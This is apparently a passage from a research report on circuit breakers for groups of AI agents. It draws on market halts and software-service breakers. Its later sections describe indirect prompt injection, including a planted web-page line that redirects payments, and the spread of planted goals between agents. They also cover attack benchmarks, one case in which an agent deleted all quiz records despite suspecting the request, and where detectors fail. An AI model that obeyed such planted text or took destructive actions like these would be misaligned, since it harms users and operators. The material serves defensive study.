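The MWCB Working Group concludes that the halts appear to have calmed the market without causing harm. Quoted prices fluctuated less after each reopening, and volatility settled near the level of other days that spring. Every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. These findings come from the exchanges that run the breaker, which may be inclined to judge it favourably, but the times and prices are easy to check.

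*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a more mixed account of the same four days. It finds that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. They also increased trading, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and the paper concludes that on balance the halts helped stabilise the market.

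### The magnet effect

A breaker might also cause unnecessary halts. Traders who expect a halt may sell sooner to avoid being unable to sell during it, and their selling pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). A large trader normally spreads a sale over time, because selling everything at once lowers the price. Near the threshold, waiting becomes risky, since a halt could block the rest of the sale. In a simplified version, let q be the probability that a halt comes before the trader has finished, L the loss from being stuck with the shares, and k the extra cost of selling them all immediately. The trader should rush when:

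q × L > k

If L is $50,000 and k is $5,000, the trader rushes once a halt is more than 10% likely. Every rushed sale lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, so traders who were willing to wait may rush too.

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing reach a similar result in a different way in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, optimistic investors borrow money to hold more shares. They can't sell during a halt, however bad the news, so they have to pay off their loans before one begins. They sell to pessimists, who will only buy at a lower price. The price near the threshold therefore reflects the pessimists' view, even if the pessimists own little of the market. The breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile, and both changes raise the chance of a halt.

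These are mathematical models, and the evidence from real markets is mixed. China's experience fits them well. In 2016, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited evidence that selling in China intensified as the market neared a 7% fall, and the subcommittee wanted to raise the first US threshold to 10%.

The MWCB Working Group later rejected that proposal. It pointed out that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without going on to reach 7%. It also argued that prices bottomed out between the thresholds on the four halt days, so they do not seem to have been drawn toward either 7% or 13%.

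The second argument is weak because the point where prices stop after a halt is poor evidence of whether sellers hurried before it. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second. Much of the selling had already happened overnight in the futures market. Stocks drifted towards the threshold during normal trading only on 18 March, over about two hours.

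A study by the WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, tests the idea more directly. Using detailed records of trades and quotes from March 2020, it found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of what a rush to sell would have produced.

A price near a threshold is likely to reach it even if the breaker has no effect. Suppose a price moves up or down at random in small equal steps. After falling 6.5%, it has a 75% chance of reaching a 7% fall before recovering to 5%, because 7% is three times closer. To show that a breaker draws prices toward its threshold, a researcher would have to find that prices reach it more often than chance predicts, or that they speed up on the way in a way not seen in similar falls without a breaker. China's two days with halts and America's four are too few to settle the question.

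### What would have happened without a halt

Trading halts happen only when the market is already in unusual trouble, so comparing halt days with ordinary days mixes the effect of the halt with the effect of the trouble. Extreme swings also tend to calm by themselves, so prices that steady after a halt might have steadied anyway.

Other events add to the difficulty. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut interest rates to nearly zero the day before the third halt and announced a lending programme the day before the fourth. Researchers often handle such problems by comparing an affected group with an unaffected one, but a market-wide halt stops every US stock at once and leaves no unaffected group.

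In August 2015, out-of-date prices kept the market-wide breaker from tripping, which accidentally provided the closest thing to a comparison between halting and not halting. SPY reached its low by 9:35 am and was back above its opening price by 9:40, when a 15-minute halt would still have had around ten minutes left. This suggests that some sharp falls reverse quickly without a market-wide halt, although hundreds of single-stock halts interrupted trading that morning.

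The S&P 500 fell by at least 7% on only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021. If an exchange had flipped a coin on each of those days to decide whether to halt trading, the experiment would have produced about eight days with a halt and eight without.

There is also no agreed way to decide whether a market halt was a false alarm. A 7% fall may be a panic or a sensible response to bad news, and the breaker trips either way. Market records therefore can't be used to estimate the probability of a real fault, which the cost rule requires. Researchers who study agents can avoid this problem by planting a known fault, running the same task hundreds of times with and without a breaker, and counting the results.

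### How far apart to set thresholds

Markets with two thresholds close together have fared badly. America's circuit breakers first tripped on 27 October 1997, in much the same way as China's. Trading stopped at 2:36 pm after the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.54%. The market reopened at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow had fallen another 200 points, which tripped the second threshold and closed the market for the day. Observers at the time thought the narrow gap and the threat of an early close may have added to the selling.

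The falls of March 2020 give an idea of how wide the gap between thresholds needs to be. After the first halt at 7%, the index fell another one to about five percentage points before turning, and never reached the second threshold at 13%. If the gap had been two points, as in China, the second threshold would have been 9%, and the index would have crossed it on three of the four days. This assumes that traders would have behaved the same under the narrower rule, and the magnet effect suggests they might have behaved worse.

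For agents, the gap between the threshold for stopping a link and the threshold for stopping the whole system should be larger than the disturbance that normally follows a restart. When a breaker restores a link, delayed messages may arrive all at once, and some tasks will fail because they missed a deadline. If the gap is too small, these messages and failures could stop the whole system even though the original fault has gone.

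Thresholds also go out of date. The exchanges first set them in points, and 250 points was 12% of the Dow in 1988. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points in early 1997, when that was about 5.4%, but by October it was only 4.54%, a drop the market had matched on 11 earlier days since 1945. They switched to percentages the next year. A company that stops its agents after 20 errors an hour would have the same problem if it doubled the number of agents.

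Percentage thresholds don't solve the problem if the market becomes more volatile. South Korea has a smaller trading halt, called a sidecar, with a lower threshold than its main one. A 5% move in stock index futures that lasts a minute suspends computerised "program" trading for five minutes, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026). An 8% fall in the main index stops all trading for 20 minutes.

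*Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that the sidecar had tripped 43 times in the main market in 2026 by 30 July, compared with 26 times in the crisis year of 2008. Industry officials told Lee that shares had often kept falling after a pause until the full halt tripped. But the full halt had tripped only eight times by then, according to *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026), so most of the 43 pauses did not end in one. Some of the pauses followed sharp rises, however, and it is not possible to tell from the counts which falls would have stopped without a pause.

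### Whether to publish the threshold

US exchanges publish their thresholds to two decimal places each morning, and traders seem to value this. After the first halt in March 2020, several members of an industry task force questioned whether the breaker should operate so soon after the market opened, but they changed their minds as they gained experience with a simple and certain rule. Stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt, which the MWCB Working Group attributes partly to practice and partly to a more gradual fall in the market that day. The exchanges test the system four times a year, and the group wants important trading firms to take part in at least one test annually. Operators of agents could also rehearse halts, to find any agents that ignore them before a real halt is needed.

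Hiding the trigger conditions from agents, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, would remove the precise threshold that the magnet effect requires. The effect occurs only when a trader knows that a halt is near, can act before it, and would lose something by waiting. An agent with a deadline might meet all three conditions if it could see its own error count. It could rush to send its unfinished work before the breaker trips, including the messages that most need checking.

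A reasonable compromise is to tell the agents' human operators the exact rule but hide the running count from the agents. The operators can then plan around halts, and the agents can't see that a halt is near and rush to act before it. This would not work for long with agents that can infer the limit from earlier halts.

### Trading that moves elsewhere

Subrahmanyam's paper also considers a stock that trades in two markets. If a halt looks likely in the main market, traders move their orders to the smaller one, and some of the volatility moves too. A breaker that covers only one market may therefore shift the problem instead of stopping it.

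A small amount of trading got past even the coordinated halts of March 2020. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that reached the public record after the halts began. The CME did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff stopped futures trading by hand when they heard about each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

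If a breaker cuts direct messages between two agents but both can still write to a shared file, the fault can continue through the file. OpenAI's agents, for instance, moved to a new channel after the company closed their first one. Software agents can do a lot in a minute, so a designer should send the stop signal automatically to every channel in the communication graph, then check for traffic on channels missing from the graph.

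### How trading restarts

Exchanges reopen trading with an auction that lets orders build up and then sets one price for all of them, so the first impatient seller does not set the price alone. The SEC (2017) also approved a new process for single stocks, under which the fixed waiting time is only a minimum and the pause continues until the stock's main exchange has managed to reopen it.

Later auctions also handled price limits better than those of August 2015. On some exchanges, if the reopening price would fall outside the limit, the exchange extends the auction and widens the limit. In March 2020, funds with this arrangement were less likely to be halted again in the half hour after reopening than funds without it. Exchanges also now restart S&P 500 futures five minutes before stocks, so that stock traders have a fresh price before their own market opens.

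The same sequence could work for agents. Messages would wait in a queue during the halt, and the agent or service with the best evidence would restart first. In the purchasing company, that would be the supplier register. The breaker would then check each waiting order against the register before releasing it. If the check took longer than expected, the orders would keep waiting.

### Why a pause helps traders more than agents

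Markets can correct a bad price. When a share becomes too cheap, the chance of a profit attracts buyers, and their orders push the price back up. These buyers may need a few minutes to notice the low price, read the news and find the money. A halt gives them that time, and the reopening auction brings their orders together with the sellers'.

A false statement among agents doesn't attract correction the way a mispriced stock does, because no public number measures how far the group's beliefs have moved from the truth, and no agent automatically gains by finding the mistake. The statement may even look better supported as more agents repeat it. Agents also don't necessarily use a pause to reconsider. An agent built on a language model acts on the text it is given, and if that text is the same after 15 minutes, the agent will probably continue as before.

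Under the adoption equation from *From Spark to Fire*, a halt during which agents check nothing delays the spread of a false statement but doesn't reduce it. Suppose a breaker stops all messages in the group of five agents after the first round, when the expected share holding the false statement is 49%. However long the halt lasts, the share is still 49% when it ends, and one round later it reaches the same 78% as without a halt.

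To do more, the reset has to change what the agents know. The operator could remove the false statement from their working text and shared files, restore an earlier saved state, or make each agent look up the disputed fact again. The food-ordering agents that Paliskara and colleagues studied did better after a halt because they had to read their messages before ordering. A timed pause without such a step helps mainly when a person is available to investigate, or when the fault is in a service that can recover on its own.

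The comparison with markets is closest when agents trade, as in the economy that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Prices there could move for the same reasons as in a stock market, and automated traders could fetch new information during a pause. Even then, a planted instruction or a wrong account number would affect the price only if enough agents acted on it.

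## Evidence from software services: error rates, delays and traffic spikes

Software services resemble groups of AI agents more closely than stock markets do. One program sends a request to another, waits for an answer and often tries again if none arrives. Engineers have long put circuit breakers between such programs, triggered by failed requests and slow replies. A designer can count both between agents too. But most of the evidence comes from engineers describing their own systems, and very little of it compares similar services with and without a breaker.

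### How a software breaker decides

Engineers usually credit the idea to Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007), although Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, notes that its true origin is unclear. Netflix later built a widely used version called Hystrix. With its default settings, it moves between the closed, open and half-open states as follows:

1. While the breaker is closed, it counts requests and failures over the last ten seconds, in ten one-second buckets. Each second, a new bucket replaces the oldest.
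2. If the window holds at least 20 requests and about half of them failed or took too long, the breaker opens.
3. While it is open, callers immediately get an error or a substitute answer.
4. After five seconds, the breaker is half-open and lets one request through.
5. If that request succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker waits again before the next test.

Spring's *Circuit Breaker* documents the window, the minimum and the percentage, and the source code on yawk.at gives the buckets and the five-second wait.

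Suppose a large company's purchasing agents consult the supplier register three times a second, and the register suddenly stops working. The window holds 30 requests, and each second three failures replace three successes, so the share of failed requests rises by 10 percentage points a second. After five seconds it reaches 50% and the breaker opens. If the register failed on only 60% of requests, the breaker would take more than eight seconds to open. If it failed on 40%, the breaker would probably never open.

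At one request a second, the window would never hold more than ten requests, which is below the minimum, so the breaker would stay closed even if every request failed. The minimum prevents false trips. If a healthy service fails on 5% of requests at random, the chance that at least ten out of 20 fail is about one in 90 million. With only four requests in the window, the chance that at least two fail is 1.4%, and a breaker that checked such a window all day would trip often.

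Some libraries count a fixed number of requests instead. SmallRye's *Circuit Breaker* gives an example in which the breaker opens when five of the last ten calls have failed. This suits agents that exchange only a few messages an hour, but the ten calls could span several hours, and the older ones may no longer reflect the agent's condition.

To count slow replies as failures, the designer has to set a time limit. Amazon's engineers choose the share of requests they are willing to cut off by mistake, such as 0.1%, and set the limit so that the other 99.9% normally finish in time. According to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* in the Amazon Builders' Library, this works badly when nearly all requests take about the same time, because a slight slowdown then pushes many of them over the limit. Agents' reply times instead vary widely by task. A language model takes much longer to write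 a contract than to confirm a price, so a single limit would be too strict for the contract or too loose for the price.

### What operators report

*Slowing Down to Speed Up*, from the workplace messaging company Slack, is one of the more detailed published accounts. The company's breakers protect the internal system that tests and releases its engineers' code. Requests to this system were growing by 10% a month, which triples them in a year. When one service became overloaded, work piled up in the next. Developers tired of waiting requested the same tests again, which made the queues longer.

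In 2020 Slack's engineers programmed their testing system to check the health of other services before sending them work. When a service is unhealthy, the system postpones tests or drops those no longer needed, such as tests of code a developer has since replaced. One breaker opens when the combined error rate of a data cache reaches 5. It reuses each reading for 60 seconds, so it can react up to a minute late. It has no half-open state, and postponed tests restart when the readings improve.

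That threshold is a total, not a share of requests, so it can go out of date as traffic grows, as the stock exchanges' point thresholds did when share prices rose.

If the monitoring system fails, Slack's breaker stays closed and the tests continue. This is sensible because the worst likely result is that some tests fail and have to run again. A breaker on payments should probably stop them when a reading is missing, because a missed fault there does far more harm than a short delay.

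Slack reports no cascading failures in its internal tools in the two years after the change, although they had been common before. Developers didn't wait longer for results, because many of the postponed tests would have failed and needed repeating. The breakers probably helped, but Slack also changed other parts of its testing process during that time and had no similar system without breakers for comparison.

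Slack's engineers had the breakers only send alerts before letting them stop any work. Operators of agents could do the same to count false trips before those trips can interrupt work.

Breakers have also caused outages. *Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes two incidents at DoorDash, a food delivery company. In one, a bot crawling the website sent badly formed requests. An internal service correctly rejected them, but another service relabelled the rejections as internal errors. A breaker counted these errors and opened, which cut off ordinary users. An attacker could likewise open a breaker between agents by sending junk that they rightly refuse, if the breaker counted their refusals as errors.

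In the other incident, a service sent requests to four others at once. When one returned an error, the calling service cancelled the remaining requests. A breaker counted the cancellations as failures and opened against a service that had never received a request. A planning agent that cancels its helpers once one of them has found the answer could trip a breaker in the same way.

### When only part of a service fails

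Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, argues that breakers fit poorly with services built to keep working when some of their parts fail. In his example, a database divides customers among three machines by initial (A–H, I–R and S–Z). If many customers named Aaron use the database at once, they overload the A–H machine, but customers on the other two machines can still use the service.

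With Hystrix's settings, whether the breaker opens depends on the mix of requests. If each machine receives a third of them and the A–H machine fails completely, only 33% of requests fail, so the breaker stays closed and the overloaded machine keeps receiving requests. If the convention raises that machine's share to 60%, the breaker opens and also blocks the 40% of requests that were working.

A separate breaker for each machine would avoid this, but callers usually don't know how a service divides its data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose keeping separate counts by each request's route or contents. At DoorDash, a bug that affected one type of order broke cancellations for every type. A breaker that counted each type separately could have blocked only the faulty cancellations.

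Evidence builds up more slowly in separate counts. If a breaker receives 30 requests in ten seconds, split evenly among ten task types, each count holds only three, below Hystrix's minimum of 20. Designers of breakers between agents would often have to choose between separate and combined counts, because one agent may handle price comparisons well but fail at contracts.

Amazon's engineers prefer limiting retries to using circuit breakers. The Builders' Library article warns that a breaker makes a system switch abruptly between two ways of working, which is hard to test and can slow recovery. In its example of how retries multiply, a request passes through five layers of services and each layer tries three times, so a failing database at the bottom receives 3⁵, or 243, times its normal load.

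A retry budget caps this growth. Under the 2026 rules in AWS's *Retry behavior*, which users currently have to switch on, each client program starts with 500 tokens. A retry after a temporary error uses 14 tokens, and the client gets them back if the retry succeeds. A request that succeeds the first time adds one token. When the tokens run out, the client stops retrying but still sends each new request once. In a complete outage, 500 tokens allow 35 retries.

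With at most two retries per request, AWS puts the failure rate at which the budget begins to drain at about 22%. That agrees with a simple model in which each attempt fails independently with probability p. A request earns one token with probability 1 − p, loses 14 if only the second retry succeeds, and loses 28 if every attempt fails. The budget breaks even when:

1 − p = 14p²(1 − p) + 28p³

The solution is p ≈ 0.215. But some requests fail however often a client sends them, and each of those uses 28 tokens. If every other request succeeds the first time, the budget drains once more than one request in 29, or 3.4%, always fails. Messages that an agent can't process would behave this way, so a budget between agents could run out at a much lower failure rate than AWS's figure.

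Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, compared the two methods in a simulation of 100 clients, with breakers that blocked only retries. The breakers began to trip at about half the expected failure rate, because each client relied on its own small sample of requests. When he divided the same traffic among more clients, the breakers tripped too early and the retry budgets ran out too slowly. A breaker outside the agents can avoid this problem by combining all their counts.

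Brooker and the Builders' Library both draw on Amazon's experience, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unrelated companies. A retry budget can keep agents from overloading each other, but it never stops the first copy of a message, so it would not prevent a single harmful instruction or payment.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some overloads continue after whatever started them has ended. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, named these metastable failures. A typical one begins with a burst of traffic that slows a service. Clients stop waiting and resend their requests, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the burst is over.

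Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that can handle ten requests a second. Clients normally send five requests a second, give up on each one after five seconds and retry up to five times. The researchers raised the traffic to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server did not recover in the remaining 30 minutes when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the queue could hold only 35.

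The difference comes from the waiting time. A request at the back of a full queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, and the client gives up long before the server reaches it. The server then spends its time on abandoned requests, while retries can raise the traffic from five requests a second to as many as 30. With the queue limited to 35 requests, the longest wait is about 3.5 seconds, and clients still get their answers in time.

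At the start of the surge, the queue grows by about five requests a second. It reaches 50 after ten seconds, when the wait is five seconds and clients begin to give up. A breaker that trips by then only has to hold back new requests for about five seconds while the server clears the queue. If it trips later, it must also stop the retries, or they will fill the queue again.

Real systems get stuck in the same way. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 21 metastable failures in a search of hundreds of public incident reports and added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases, and outages most often lasted four to ten hours. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures. Because companies publish reports mainly about serious incidents, these figures don't show how many overloads end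 harmlessly on their own.

Twitter engineers tested a service by sending it extra traffic on a busy day. Traffic peaked at about minute 48. The operators began cutting it at minute 83 and cut it further at minute 106. By then the load was more than 20% lower than before the peak, but the share of successful requests was still falling. Waiting jobs had filled the computers' memory, and freeing memory slowed the jobs further. The service recovered only when the operators restarted it.

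Huang and colleagues also give a condition under which a service should always recover once the trigger is gone. If the feedback can multiply the load by at most w and leaves the service's capacity unchanged, the normal load must satisfy:

normal load < normal capacity / w

Two retries per request can triple the work, so a service that can handle 300 requests a second is safe only when it receives fewer than 100, not counting retries. Most operators find that much spare capacity too expensive and accept some risk. They then need to act on an overload before it grows large enough to continue after its cause is removed.

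Under the cost rule, a weak warning can justify halting early. Suppose a one-minute pause would prevent a four-hour outage, and every minute of lost service is equally harmful. C is then one minute and H is 239 minutes, so the pause is worthwhile if the chance of such an outage exceeds 1/240, or about 0.4%. A later halt prevents less of the outage and may require a restart, which raises C.

A breaker suits this problem because it interrupts the loop. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) note repeated reports that only drastic steps, such as restarting the system or disabling communication, can stop a failure in progress. They also show how to prevent one kind of failure, the retry storm. In their model, it disappeared when clients waited longer after each failed attempt. They argue that handling original requests before retries can work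 even better because it adds no such delay.

Brooker (2022) argues that a long overload can be relieved only by reducing work, not by deferring it. Slack's system both postpones tests and drops them. A breaker between agents could likewise discard repeated requests during a halt, so that they don't all arrive when messages are allowed through again.

### Applying these triggers to agents

AG2, an open-source framework for building groups of agents, can connect to a library with a breaker much like the ones in software services. In the example in AG2's *Veronica Core*, the breaker opens after an agent gives three empty replies in a row. After that, any call to that agent immediately returns an empty reply. Each agent has its own breaker, so one failing agent doesn't block the others. An operator or program can also stop every agent by putting the group into a safe mode, which takes two separate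 steps to leave.

If a healthy agent gave empty replies at random 2% of the time, the chance that any three given replies were all empty would be one in 125,000. But AG2 also uses an empty reply to mean that an agent has nothing to say, so an agent that is rightly silent three times in a row would trip the breaker. An agent that failed with an empty reply every second time would never trip it. A tripped breaker also produces an empty reply, so the caller can't distinguish it from a silent agent.

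AG2's demonstration uses simple programmed stand-ins instead of language models. It shows how the breaker works, but not how often real agents would trip it.

A halt can create traffic if agents respond by retrying. AWS found a similar problem in programs that repeatedly request new work from a service. When such a program has used up its retry budget, AWS's software waits before returning an error, because the program would otherwise send another request immediately. Agents also work in loops, so a breaker should delay its refusals or specify when to retry.

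Another way to contain failures is to have agents send messages through a durable queue instead of calling each other directly, as AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP01 Implement a resilient messaging layer* recommends. If five agents must all be working at once and each is available 99% of the time, the chain is available only about 95% of the time. With a queue, a message can wait until its recipient is back. A message that fails repeatedly goes to a separate queue for inspection, so it doesn't hold up the others.

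Message rates, repeated exchanges and spending can reveal agents that are busy without making progress. Suppose the price checker asks the researcher for a better quote, the researcher sends the same quote, and the price checker asks again. They send four messages a minute, at $0.05 each. A limit of ten messages a minute would never be reached. A breaker that trips after five identical exchanges would stop them in two and a half minutes, while a $20 spending limit would take 100 minutes.

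Language models can word the same request in many ways, so a loop detector should compare the supplier, item and price instead of the exact text. It also needs to ignore useful repetition, such as exchanges between a writer and an editor that each improve a draft. A spending limit works however the agents word their messages, but it acts late and can stop a task that is expensive for good reason. It is therefore more useful as a backstop than an early warning.

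### Twenty helpers at once

Message rates vary widely between healthy tasks, so a single threshold can cause both kinds of error. Suppose the purchasing company's planner normally sends about three messages a minute while handling an order, and the breaker trips if it sends more than ten a minute. Each morning the planner reviews 20 suppliers by starting 20 helpers at once, with one message each. The breaker trips on the eleventh message even though nothing is wrong, and only ten helpers receive their instructions.

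Raising the limit to 30 for every task would let the review through, but it would also hide trouble in ordinary orders. The company could instead set a limit of six messages a minute for orders and 30 for reviews:

| What the planner is doing | Messages in a minute | One limit of 10 | Limit for each task type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling a normal order | 3 | Continues | Continues |
| Repeating itself on an order | 8 | Missed fault | Trips correctly |
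| Starting 20 helpers for a review | 20 | False trip | Continues |
| Starting helpers repeatedly by mistake | 60 | Trips correctly | Trips correctly |

The separate limits prevent the false trip and catch the fault that the single limit missed. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker* says that fixed thresholds can work poorly in software services, and that designers can adjust them to traffic patterns and past failure rates.

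The company could choose its limits the way Amazon chooses its time limits. If it accepts false trips in 1% of healthy reviews, it would set the limit just high enough that 99% of past reviews stayed below it, even in their busiest minute. With only 200 past reviews, this estimate would be rough because it would depend largely on two unusual mornings. A new type of task has no history, so the breaker could start by only sending alerts, as Slack's did.

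The task type should come from the user's request or the company's own software rather than from the planner, because a faulty or manipulated planner could label an order as a review and get the higher limit. A small loop could also stay under a review's higher limit and go unnoticed. The breaker could catch it by also counting messages on each link, because 20 messages to the same helper are abnormal even where one message to each of 20 helpers is normal.

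### Wrong messages that count as successes

Error and traffic signals work best for faults that produce failures, delays or unusual volume, such as the volume-driven outage involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026. They don't detect well-formed messages with wrong content, such as the purchasing agents' order with the wrong account number. Hystrix would count each step of that order as a success, which would lower the failure rate and make the breaker less likely to trip.

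## Experiments on instructions planted in agents' messages

Suppose a fraudster adds a line to a supplier's web page telling any AI agent that reads it to send payments to a new account. The purchasing company's researcher agent opens the page to look up a price. If the agent obeys the line, it follows an order from someone with no right to give one. Such text is an injected instruction, and security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection. An injected instruction differs from a false fact, such as a wrong account number, because it tells the agent to do something.

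### Why agents obey text that arrives as data

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the results of its tools as one body of text. Models usually give priority to the operator and the user, but not reliably. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a model can't recognise hostile text by checking whether the text changed its behaviour, because useful evidence changes it too.

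Some outside instructions are also legitimate. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a cooking assistant orders the ingredients listed in a website's recipe. The recipe may determine what the assistant buys. If the same page names a payment card, the assistant should ignore that instruction, because the user never authorized the website to choose how to pay.

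### How an instruction reaches a second agent

The purchasing company's researcher could pass on the fraudster's line by repeating it in a message, storing it in the order file, or delegating the account change to the payer. The payer would then see a request from a colleague, with no sign that it came from a web page.

Researchers first demonstrated this kind of spread in 2024. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), the Morris II project showed that planted text could copy itself through AI applications like a computer worm, and Prompt Infection showed the same for messages sent directly between agents.

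More recent experiments suggest that planted goals often fail to spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents a goal to spread and let it send private messages to the others. They counted an agent as converted only if its memory file clearly promoted the goal at the end. A harmful goal, the dominance of AI over humans, spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless goals spread more easily. When the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to convert the rest, most attempts failed at the second step. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune.

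In longer chains, agents kept passing something on, but the goal often changed as each agent reworded it. A breaker that only searches for copies of a known attack could therefore miss the attack after a few handoffs.

How agents are connected also affects how much text survives as it passes between them. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) followed marked pieces of text through groups of agents running GPT-4.1 mini. Between 96% and 100% survived where agents could reach each other directly, compared with 78% in a branching tree and 50% where several branches merged. In a small group-chat test from *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one agent gave away a secret, but the other two did not repeat it.

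### Two benchmarks of attacks on groups of agents

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 attack scenarios and 100 harmless tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each scenario used a group of four agents, and the researchers tested ten models. Fifty of the attacks were indirect injections, which counted as successful if an agent used a tool that the planted text told it to use.

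These injections succeeded 27.4% of the time on average when a central orchestrator planned the work and assigned each step, 51.8% when agents chose who went next, and 56.4% when they took fixed turns. The difference was larger for GPT-4o, at 8% with the orchestrator and 50% with fixed turns. The orchestrator probably helps by bringing the agents back to the user's plan, but an attacker who takes control of it also controls the other agents.

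In one run, an agent said that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious but deleted them anyway, so an agent's own suspicion evidently isn't enough to stop it.

The second benchmark, *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests agent cascading injection, in which an attack on one agent spreads to others that trust its output. Sharma and King (2025) named this kind of attack in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*. *ACIArena* combines 28 attacks with tasks in mathematics, coding, science and medicine, giving 1,356 test cases for six widely used multi-agent systems.

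With GPT-4o-mini, attempts to hijack a debate among agents succeeded in every coding case but only 17% of mathematics cases. The researchers suggest that code is vulnerable because it can carry out a planted instruction directly. A breaker could therefore trip at a lower threshold on links that carry code.

Layout alone was a poor predictor of whether an attack would work. When the researchers kept the layout and changed the agents' roles, an attack that had almost always worked could become largely ineffective. A low attack success rate also doesn't always show that a system is secure. A system called CAMEL was never hijacked in the medical cases, but it completed only 7% of the medical tasks even when it was not under attack, so it may have been bad at following any instruction.

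### Trained classifiers

The cheapest detector is a classifier, a small model that learns from examples of attacks and harmless text and gives each message a score.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on text that agents receive from their tools. Liu replayed the correct steps for tasks in two simulated settings, so that all the results were harmless, then planted known attacks in copies. AgentDojo simulates office, travel and banking work, and τ-bench simulates customer service. A third test set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%:

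| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% |

PIGuard's training data included BIPIA material, which explains its high score on that test. The data also included most of the attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught those attacks no more often than attacks it had not been trained on. A high score on a published test may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a company's own traffic.

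False positive rates were more consistent between the two agent settings, and detectors that often flagged harmless text in one usually did so in the other. At its normal threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless results, including a confirmation that a password had changed. Because a task can involve several results, these flags would have stopped 60% of the tasks.

Attacks may be harder to detect in messages between agents than in tool results, because the messages look like ordinary requests. In the tests for *CASPIAN*, the classifier Prompt Guard 2 caught only 28% of attacks on one agent framework at a 5% false positive rate. When An and colleagues added a different classifier to a team of coding agents, hijacking didn't fall, and the share of harmless tasks the team completed dropped from 58% to 26%.

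### Harmless text about attacks

Classifiers also wrongly flag text that discusses instructions without giving any. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless tool results in Liu's two agent settings, but in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) it flagged 21.3% of 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quoted or described attacks. A simpler classifier based on short pieces of text flagged 51.9% of them.

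*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found a similar jump. Its best detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of harmless prompts on security and related topics from public collections, and 48% of harder harmless prompts written for the test. Raising the threshold didn't solve this, because in one typical run about a third of these harmless texts scored 0.9 or more out of 1. A very high score therefore doesn't confirm an attack.

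Detectors improve with better training examples. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small detector on pairs of web pages that were identical except for the planted instruction. When it read the pages' HTML, the detector caught about 98% of attacked pages and flagged 1.35% of clean ones. However, the test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, so Liu's results are a reason for caution about using it elsewhere.

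### A second model as judge

A general-purpose language model can also judge a message and take the user's request into account. In Liu's tests, two small models used as judges caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the agent settings at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than the best classifier caught.

Chen and colleagues tested newer, larger models on web pages. Based on the published accuracy figures, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacked pages but flagged 14% of clean ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4%. Under the cost rule, GPT-6 Astra would suit a breaker whose false alarms do little harm, and Claude Opus 5.5 would suit one whose false alarms do a lot.

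What a judge catches also depends on the question it is asked. One of Liu's judges, asked whether a text tried to cause an unwanted action, caught over 60% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the agent answered the user. Chen and colleagues found that some models recognised an injected instruction when asked to look for one, yet followed the same instruction while doing a task.

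A judge catches more attacks when it sees more of the conversation, but it also acts later. In the *CASPIAN* tests, a judge that saw one turn at a time caught 41% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. With the last ten turns it caught 61%, and with the complete record it caught 71%, but only after the run had ended.

### Checking who gave the order

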